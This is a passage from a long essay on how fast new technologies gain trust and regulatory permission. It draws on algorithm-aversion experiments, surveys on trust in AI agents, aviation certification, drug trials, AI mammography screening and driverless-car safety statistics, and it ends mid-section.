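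An experiment by Berger, Adam and colleagues, *Watch Me Improve* (2021), only partly fits this explanation. People initially relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know. After seeing both make errors, they relied less on the algorithm, but this difference disappeared when the algorithm visibly improved with experience. A firm may therefore forgive an early failure more readily if the developer can show that the same mistake won't happen again.

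People are also more willing to delegate when they keep some control. In a 2018 study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This may help explain why Claude Code users delegate more over time although they must see many errors. Someone who can stop an agent at any moment takes less risk in starting it. In Anthropic's study, users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

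These experiments mostly used simple forecasts with an immediate score, and the participants had little at stake. An airline that has watched an agent handle 100,000 refunds is unlikely to abandon it over a single error. The results are more relevant to the first weeks of deployment, when one conspicuous mistake can end a trial even if the agent's overall error rate would have justified continuing. The experiments on suspicion after an AI failure showed that such a mistake can also damage trust in other AI systems, regardless of their records.

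### What people say about trust

Surveys consistently find that trust in AI agents lags behind their use. Fortune (2025) reports a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders in which 6% fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes on their own, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Workato and Amazon Web Services, which both sell AI products, sponsored the research. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, June 2026) describes a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals. It found that use of agents at work had risen sharply over the previous year, but most organizations still limited what agents could do alone, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security.

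*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by November, more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and 87% said their controls needed to work better. These surveys asked different people different questions, so the rise from 6% to over half isn't a trend. Letting an agent act on its own in some task also requires much less confidence than fully trusting it with a core process.

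The public shows a similar gap between trust and use. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and reported in 2025 that 46% were willing to trust AI, but 66% used it regularly. About two thirds of the employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. Low stated trust evidently didn't stop people from delegating, at least when the stakes seemed small.

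Firms also keep investing after bad experiences. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey by Sinch, which sells communications software, in which 74% of large companies had withdrawn or scaled back an AI agent. Even so, 62% had agents in production and 98% were increasing their investment in AI. Most of these firms seem to have blamed only the agent that failed and then tried another.

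## Aviation and medicine: proof before permission

An airline can decide for itself when to trust an AI agent with refunds, but a government agency demands evidence that a new type of airplane is safe enough before it can carry passengers, or that a new drug is ready before a company can sell it. Aviation and medicine therefore offer well-documented examples of acceptance periods, the time between when a technology works and when it is permitted or trusted for general use without special supervision.

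### One failure in a billion hours

For each kind of failure that would destroy an airliner, the usual design target is less than one occurrence per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where this number came from. Airliners were having about four accidents per million flight hours, and system faults caused roughly a tenth of them, or four per ten million hours. Regulators aimed for less than one per ten million. They assumed that a large airplane had about 100 kinds of failure that could each cause a fatal accident, and allowed each kind a hundredth of the total, which is one per billion hours.

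The target therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the airplane as a whole. Suppose 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly for 60,000 hours. A failure that occurs once per billion hours has about a 6% chance of happening in the fleet's 60 million hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) calls a failure "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it during the working life of all airplanes of a type. But if all 100 kinds of failure each occurred once per billion hours, the fleet would have about six accidents.

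Nobody can test an airplane for a billion hours before selling it, so for hardware, engineers measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often the whole system will. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. By the rule of three, about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure would be enough to show that each pump fails no more than once in 100,000 hours.

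This method doesn't work for software. In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software doesn't wear out as a pump does. Its faults are there from the start and cause an error only when a particular input arrives. They considered a system that should fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once in ten billion hours, and calculated how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure.

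| Copies tested at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would give only a very rough estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they removed six. Flight software that receives ten inputs a second needs a failure rate of about three in a quadrillion inputs. At the same rate of improvement, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

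The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the computer take the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and their errors are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. To prove that shared errors are rare enough, engineers would have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Companies that use one AI model to check another have the same problem.

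Slow systems that developers can test quickly are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. This rarely helps with aircraft, but many AI agents make only a few decisions a day. For them, the obstacle is the time needed to check each answer, a problem Butler and Finelli also mention.

Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only modest claims about software reliability. Aviation regulators therefore judge how carefully a company has specified, reviewed and tested its software, and demand more care when a failure would be worse. A large language model can't easily pass such a review, because its developers didn't write its behavior as requirements that an inspector could trace to particular lines of code.

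### How two-engine airliners won permission to cross oceans

Regulators used engine shutdowns, a kind of near miss, to decide how far a twin-engine airliner could fly from an airport. If one engine fails over the ocean, the airplane has to reach land on the remaining engine, and it crashes only if that one fails too.

The US rule began in 1936, when airlines had to show that their routes had a landing field at least every 100 miles, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). In 1953, the limit became 60 minutes' flight from an airport at the airplane's speed with one engine out. Jet engines later proved much more reliable, and airlines asked for exceptions. The FAA allowed 75 minutes over the Caribbean in 1977 and then created a general program called ETOPS, originally short for extended twin-engine operations.

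The permitted distance grew as engines became more reliable. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives most of the limits, and CustomsMobile's copy of the US rules gives the strictest shutdown rate. The last column is a rough estimate of the risk that both engines fail.

| Year | Permitted time from an airport | Highest engine shutdown rate | Double failures per billion flight hours |
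|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 hours | 10 |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 hours | 2.4 |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 1 in 50,000 hours | 2.8 |
| 2007 | Over 180 minutes on approved routes (330 in this estimate) | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1.1 |

Let λ be the chance that an engine shuts down in an hour and *T* the flying time to the airport in hours. One of the two engines shuts down in a given hour with a probability of about 2λ, and the other then fails on the way to the airport with a probability of about λ*T*. The risk of losing both is therefore about:

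2λ²*T* per flight hour

Because the shutdown rate is squared, halving it cuts the risk to a quarter. The FAA could therefore let airplanes fly farther from land even as the risk fell. The estimate overstates the risk because an airplane spends only part of its flight at the greatest distance from an airport, though it may also miss some risk because the engines may share a fault. In 1983, all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet lost power because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. ETOPS rules now restrict identical maintenance on both engines.

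Before approving an airplane and engine for ETOPS, the FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of airline service worldwide. Fifty two-engine airplanes flying ten hours a day would take 250 days to accumulate that. At the highest shutdown rate allowed for 120-minute approval, they would have about 12 engine shutdowns, enough for a useful estimate of the rate, but only about a one in 800 chance of a double failure. Each airline also needed a year's experience with the airplane before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before it could fly 180.

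ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while engine shutdown rates fell to less than half those of the 1980s. The FAA credits much of this improvement to its own requirements. If the FAA is right, demanding proof improved the technology as well as delaying its use.

The waits also became shorter. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a way to approve a new airplane without any service record. Boeing had to show through design reviews and demanding tests that the 777 didn't have the faults that had caused trouble in earlier airplanes. The airplane received 180-minute approval in May 1995, just before it first carried passengers. Airlines also got a faster process, which let them win ETOPS approval without first building up experience with the airplane. By 2008, most airlines approved since its introduction had used it.

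Even if the first system of a kind takes a long time to gain acceptance, its successors may therefore take less. But the FAA could shorten the wait because engineers understood why engines fail. An AI developer usually can't identify what caused an old model to invent legal citations and show that the new model lacks it.

### Trust withdrawn and permission withheld

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and airlines began flying it that May. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize an MCAS malfunction and respond within about four seconds. It therefore didn't classify the malfunction as catastrophic, so the billion-hour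 target didn't apply to it.

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, FAA analysts estimated that the airplane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the MAX a day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, after 20 months, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023.

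Earlier 737s had flown for half a century, which gave people reason to trust the new model but provided no evidence about MCAS. The FAA had also let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. A demand for proof can therefore fail if the evidence comes from an older version or the regulator relies too heavily on the manufacturer. However, regulators could ground one model and specify the changes it needed while older 737s kept flying.

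A regulator can also withdraw permission because operators break its conditions. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that in September the FAA stopped letting pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets without a second pilot, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules. By late October, the FAA was considering a new certification route that could restore the permission, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026).

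Large airliners still need two pilots, although a British airliner landed automatically with passengers aboard in 1965. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two at the controls of every passenger jet. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* names Airbus and Dassault among the supporters and says that EASA was considering limited use as early as 2027.

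That now looks very unlikely. A research project for EASA found that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. The problems included detecting when the lone pilot had fallen ill or asleep, and replacing the checks pilots make on each other's work. EASA wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots before it considers removing one.

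Politics would probably slow the change even if the technology passed. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation joined a campaign to keep two pilots on every passenger flight (*Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*). Its members have an interest in keeping their jobs as well as in passenger safety. But existing automation flies the airplane without doing everything a second pilot does, so regulators aren't simply holding back a finished technology.

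### Drug trials and the cost of waiting

Drug companies test a new drug on people in stages. In Phase 1, they usually give it to a few dozen volunteers to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients with the disease to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If regulators approve the drug, they keep watching for side effects that were too rare to show up in the trials. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and the process often takes most of a decade.

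In 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, the US began requiring companies to show that drugs were safe, but not that they worked. Senator Estes Kefauver was already investigating expensive and ineffective drugs when doctors in Europe discovered that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it because she wanted better safety data. The scandal helped Kefauver's bill become law in 1962, and companies have since had to prove effectiveness with well-controlled studies.

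Thalidomide was a safety failure, so it was a weak argument for testing whether drugs worked. Stronger evidence came later, when the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and found roughly 1,050 of them ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing these drugs for years without discovering this.

Critics answer that the law also delays drugs that work. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half since 1962, and concluded that patients had lost more than they had gained. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could have saved about 10,000 American lives a year. But doctors discovered only after practolol was in general use that it damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from most uses in the mid-1970s.

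To illustrate what the two sides disagree about, suppose ten drugs enter trials. One would save 1,000 lives a year, and the other nine don't work and would each kill *H* people a year. Releasing all ten at once would save more people than it killed only if *H* were below about 111 (1,000 divided by 9). Regulators get more blame for approving a drug too early than for approving one too late, because people can identify the victims of a bad drug but not the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner.

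The best evidence on delay comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before the new deadlines had more safety problems later. Because the law didn't shorten the trials, these results support reviewing evidence faster but not requiring less of it.

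Trials can also be short if results appear quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main stage of their Covid-19 vaccine trial in July 2020 and won emergency authorization in the United States that December. They enrolled more than 43,000 people during a pandemic, so they soon had 170 infections, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. A trial of a vaccine against a rare disease would need many more people or much more time to produce the same evidence.

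### Why anesthesia spread faster than antisepsis

Some surgical methods spread far more slowly than others in the nineteenth century, although no agency controlled them. In October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a growth from the patient's neck. Surgeons in London and Paris were using ether by December, and it had reached most of the world by the middle of 1847. Surgeons didn't wait for proof that ether was safe. In January 1848, a 15-year-old English girl, Hannah Greener, died after inhaling chloroform, a newer anesthetic, but doctors continued to use it.

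Joseph Lister began treating wounds with carbolic acid in 1865 to kill the germs that cause infection, and published his results in 1867. Of his amputation patients, 16 of 35 died before he used the acid and six of 40 died afterwards. Many surgeons still ignored his methods more than a decade later, and antisepsis became routine only toward the end of the century.

Surgeons could tell from one operation that ether worked, because the patient stopped screaming, but they could see the benefit of Lister's carbolic acid only by comparing deaths over many operations. At Lister's death rates, a surgeon who did five amputations a year would lose at most one patient a year about a quarter of the time without carbolic acid and about five sixths of the time with it. A good year without it or a bad year with it could therefore mislead a surgeon. Surgeons who didn't believe in germs also found Lister's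 theory hard to accept.

The surgeon Atul Gawande adds another reason in *Slow Ideas* (2013). Ether made surgeons' work easier, since they no longer had to hurry while assistants held the patient down. Carbolic acid made the work harder and burned their hands. The two explanations are difficult to separate because ether both eased the work and had an immediately visible effect. Both suggest that people will adopt AI fastest where it saves them effort and they can see the result at once, and more slowly where its benefit is fewer rare errors.

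### AI in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening has the problem Lister had. Most women screened don't have cancer, so a clinic can't judge an AI by how well it seems to do in a week. The largest completed randomized trial of AI in breast screening assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening or screening with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software decided whether a scan needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

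Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a normal result, so AI helped find more cancers without raising more false alarms. Interim results had already shown 44% less reading work with AI. For example, if one radiologist reads 88 of every 100 scans and two read the other 12, they do 112 readings instead of the 200 needed when two radiologists read every scan.

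The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial didn't prove that AI reduces these cancers, because the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the AI method met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%.

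The first women joined the study in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. Some hospitals started using the method before then. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use it. According to Kristina Lång, who led the study, the regions mainly need to connect the software to their existing systems.

A radiologist still read every scan in the Swedish trial, but other evidence suggests that AI could do more. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

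AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial with 31,301 women in which AI dismissed the low-risk scans by itself, which would have reduced radiologists' work by 63.6%. The researchers also had every scan read in the ordinary way, so they could test the AI's independent decisions without any woman depending on them.

Countries have responded to this evidence differently. In New South Wales, Australia, software now replaces one of the two radiologists for women having their first screening (Rough, 2026, *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*). An earlier, limited introduction had reduced callbacks by 20%. The United Kingdom is still testing the same change, on 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). Its regulators, or at least its health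 service, want their own evidence even though the Swedish trial was large and well designed. Different equipment, patients and radiologists could change the results, but repeating the work delays any benefit.

### AI that decides without a doctor

In September 2026, the German company Vara announced European certification for software that can report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). Certification lets the company sell the product for this use, but a screening program may have stricter rules. Germany's program, for example, requires two independent radiologists to read each scan, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

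The FDA has allowed AI to make some diagnoses alone since April 2018, when it authorized IDx-DR. The software examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and indicates whether a primary care clinic should send the patient to a specialist. In a trial of about 900 patients, it detected roughly 87% of cases that needed a specialist and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients. The company that makes IDx-DR accepted liability for the software's diagnoses, which removed one reason for doctors to avoid using it.

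Few patients benefited at first. In a large database of US insurance claims, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 for AI examinations of this kind in more than five years, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. The database doesn't cover everyone, and insurers had no specific billing code for the examination until 2021. But clinics also had to buy a camera, train staff and fit the test into appointments. These changes took much longer than getting permission to use the AI.

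Prescribing has moved more cautiously. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. A doctor still writes the original prescription, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream but not for a drug that is dangerous in the wrong dose.

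### Where the comparison with general AI fails

The dates of these cases suggest that permission is often not the longest wait.

| Technology | First good evidence that it worked | Permission | General use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether anesthesia | 1846 | Not needed | 1847 |
| Antiseptic surgery | 1867 | Not needed | 1890s |
| Two-engine flights two hours from an airport | Early 1980s | 1985 | More than 1,000 ETOPS flights a day by 2004 |
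| Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine | November 2020 | December 2020 | 2021 |
| AI diagnosis of diabetic eye damage | 2017 | 2018 | Still rare in 2023 |
| AI-supported mammography | 2023 | Varies by country | Spreading in Sweden in 2026 |

Antisepsis took the longest to spread, although surgeons needed no approval to use it, and eye-screening AI was still rare five years after it was approved. A regulator can even speed up adoption by collecting evidence that individual users couldn't gather themselves. Passengers couldn't judge an engine's shutdown rate, for example, but they could rely on the FAA to do so.

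General AI systems are harder to approve in this way, partly because developers replace them often, while an engine of a given type stays much the same for years. The Swedish mammography trial took 57 months from the first participant to the final results. If a developer replaced its model every four months, 14 newer versions would have appeared in that time. The FDA now lets makers of medical AI agree in advance on some changes that won't need a new application. This works best when the system has one narrow task and a standard test.

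Regulators in aviation and medicine can also count failures. An engine either shuts down or keeps running, and a cancer that screening missed usually shows up later. Nobody keeps a similar count of bad advice in business plans or subtle errors in legal drafts. Even if someone did, an acceptable failure rate on one task would be little guide to another, and a general model may have millions of different uses.

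General AI has no single regulator that everyone must satisfy. National authorities disagree even in aviation and medicine, as they did over the 737 MAX and now do over mammograms, but each can block a product in its own territory. An airline that wants AI to decide refunds needs no comparable approval, so it can start on the day a new model is released unless it chooses to wait or its insurer stops it.

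Where an authority does require proof, users of general AI can often avoid the requirement. Doctors already do something similar with drugs. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors can legally prescribe it for others, and they do so in about a fifth of US prescriptions. A general chatbot can reach the public without approval for any medical use. Patients can ask it about a lump or a dose as soon as it is released, while developers of software that only reads mammograms must wait for trial results before releasing it.

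## Automobiles: mass use first, safety rules later

Ordinary cars, like general chatbots, reached the public without anyone first proving them safe. Americans bought millions of cars when driving a mile was many times deadlier than it is now, and the federal government set no safety standards for them until the 1960s. Driverless cars use the same roads but have taken much longer to gain acceptance.

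### Ownership and deaths before 1966

US government statistics show how far the car had spread before Congress acted.

| Year | Motor vehicles per 1,000 people | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 5 | 1,600 | Unknown |
| 1921 | 97 | 13,300 | 24.1 |
| 1930 | 217 | 31,200 | 15.1 |
| 1950 | 323 | 33,200 | 7.2 |
| 1966 | 478 | 50,900 | 5.5 |

By 1930, about 60% of American families owned a car. Road deaths fell to 1.73 per 100 million miles driven in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study. The 1921 rate was about 22 times the 2013 rate. If the 1966 rate had been as low as the 2013 rate, about 10,000 people would have died on American roads that year instead of 50,900.

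States regulated drivers and traffic from early on, starting in Connecticut's case with a speed limit for cars in 1901. But Congress didn't pass the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act until September 1966, a year after Ralph Nader, in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, accused carmakers of neglecting safety. Most of the first federal standards, which covered things like seat belts and steering columns, applied to cars built from January 1968.

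The death rate per mile driven had already fallen by more than three quarters between 1921 and 1966, probably because of better roads, better brakes and more experienced drivers. But Americans drove so much more that the number of deaths each year almost quadrupled.

### Why people accepted the risk

Car buyers benefited immediately. A farmer with a car could reach town in minutes instead of hours, and the price of a Ford Model T fell from $850 in 1908 to $260 in 1925. Buyers also chose to take the risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. Psychologists later found that dread and unfamiliarity also strongly affect which risks people accept, so the exact ratio means little.

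Drivers also took most of the blame. After a crash, police and courts asked who had been careless, not whether the car could have protected the people in it. As late as 1966, a US appeals court ruled in *Evans v. General Motors* that a carmaker had no duty to design cars that were safe in a collision. Another appeals court ruled the opposite in 1968.

Pedestrians had not chosen the risk, and many objected. In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for devices that would keep cars below 25 miles per hour, according to the historian Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Car dealers and motorists campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. The industry also helped to popularize the word "jaywalker", which put the blame on people who crossed the street in the wrong place. So the public accepted cars partly because the people who made and drove them won political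 fights. Cars were also easier to accept because deaths came one or two at a time, with a different driver each time, and no single crash threatened the whole industry.

### AI uses that resemble the early car

People who ask a chatbot about a rash or a tax form are in a similar position to early drivers. They choose to ask, get an answer within seconds and suffer much of the harm if it is wrong. The mistakes are scattered among millions of conversations, and few make the news. The same is largely true of programmers who let an agent work on their own projects. The history of the car suggests that such uses can become common while errors are still frequent. This has already happened among the employees who told the University of Melbourne and KPMG that they rely on AI without checking it.

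An airline's AI refund agent is less like the early car, because passengers didn't choose it and can blame every mistake on the same company. Many uses fall in between. When a landlord asks a chatbot to write an eviction notice, for example, the landlord chooses the tool and saves time, but the tenant may suffer most from a mistake.

Cars show how much this difference matters. Carmakers already sell systems that steer and brake but require a driver to stay alert, which engineers call Level 2 automation. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes these systems as widely available, though the monotony of supervising them wears down attention and many drivers trust them too much. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US car insurers fund.) Level 4 systems need no supervision under certain conditions, such as within a mapped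 part of a city. They have spread much more slowly, and capability is only part of the reason. The owner chooses to use a Level 2 system and usually remains responsible, although the Tesla verdict shows that a jury may make the manufacturer share the blame.

### From prototype to paid rides

In 1995, a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States while researchers worked the pedals. A person had to steer for the other 2%, or more than 50 miles. Ten years later, five vehicles with nobody aboard finished a 132-mile desert course with no ordinary traffic, in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

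Google started its self-driving car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. In 2015, a blind man rode alone in one of its cars through Austin, Texas. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

The length of the acceptance period therefore depends on when we consider the technology to have worked. It was 15 years if we count from the desert race, but only five if we count from the ride in Austin. Much of the longer wait was for the technology itself, because in the early years Google's engineers were still making the cars reliable enough to drive without help. Even now, a Waymo car can request information from a remote worker when its software has trouble with a situation.

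Use of Waymo's driverless cars grew quickly after the public launch. *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reports that they covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In September 2026, Waymo gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California, or 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But Waymo's total driverless mileage through June 2026 was less than 0.01% of the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

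### Why 275 million miles?

Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. Showing that they match the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take about 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They also calculated the distances needed for harder tests and for tests based on injuries, which had a reported rate of 77 per 100 million miles.

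| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row assumes that the developer wants an 80% chance of passing the test. The 100 cars would need about 500 years to complete the test for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test drives alone before releasing them. They recommended simulations, limited trials with the public, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

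The safer driverless cars are, the fewer miles it takes to show that they are safer than human drivers. If they caused 80% fewer deaths than people do, a test of 580 million miles would have about an 87% chance of showing it. Human drivers would cause about six deaths over that distance, and the cars would pass if they caused no more than two.

Regulators in Arizona and California let Waymo carry the public when it had driven far fewer than 275 million miles. Waymo gathered most of its evidence on these trips, first in one city and then in others. The states accepted a risk that nobody could yet measure, but limited how many people it affected.

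### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers in the same areas. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
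| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, compared with about 180 for Waymo. Chance can't explain a difference this large. But at the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo were as deadly as human drivers, it would have about a 5% chance of going that far with no deaths and a 15% chance of exactly one.

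In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Waymo was not to blame, but the death counts in its comparison, which includes crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to reach a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Its results for crashes causing serious injury or death are encouraging, with about three where human drivers would have had 58. But a car that is excellent at preventing injuries could still have a rare fault that kills people.

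The injury figures depend on several choices, but none seems able to explain the whole difference between Waymo and human drivers. People fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to account for them. Without that correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Hubbard points out that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so there are fewer people to injure. Even if full cars doubled Waymo's injury rate, it would still be 64% below the human rate. Airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and the figures for airbag deployments also suggest that empty cars aren't the main explanation.

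Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so an attentive driver would do better. Streetsblog (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, calls the human standard "way too low". A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, cited by Waymo, partly answers this objection. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, which have better safety features. But the insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, and drivers of recent models can also be drunk, tired or distracted.

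The IIHS study provides a more independent check. Its researchers read the reports that driverless-car companies must send to the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. From 1,692 records they identified 977 separate incidents, of which 736 were real crashes on public roads with the automation on. Only 22% of those crashes seemed serious enough to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

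IIHS found that Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo's own analysis shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Waymo and IIHS count different kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts for the busy districts where its taxis spend much of their time, while IIHS compares them with drivers across the urban area. The similar overall results on injuries are good evidence that the benefit is real, but weaker evidence of its exact size in any one city.

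Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data. They had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, because companies must report crashes but not how far their cars drive. Other companies don't publish comparable figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's record therefore can't be generalized to all driverless cars. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven too little.

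### How Uber and Cruise lost their programs

A single crash can affect deployment more than the overall crash rate does. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, even though a safety driver was behind the wheel. Uber suspended its tests after the crash and sold the program in 2020.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, won permission in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than two months later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

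Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars. In 2024, it admitted to sending federal investigators a false report, which left out that the car had dragged the woman. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion. The crash revealed a serious fault, but Cruise might have kept more of its permission to operate if it had reported it honestly. When a regulator relies on a company to report its own failures, a false report gives the regulator little reason to trust the rest of the company's record.

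### California's freeway ban

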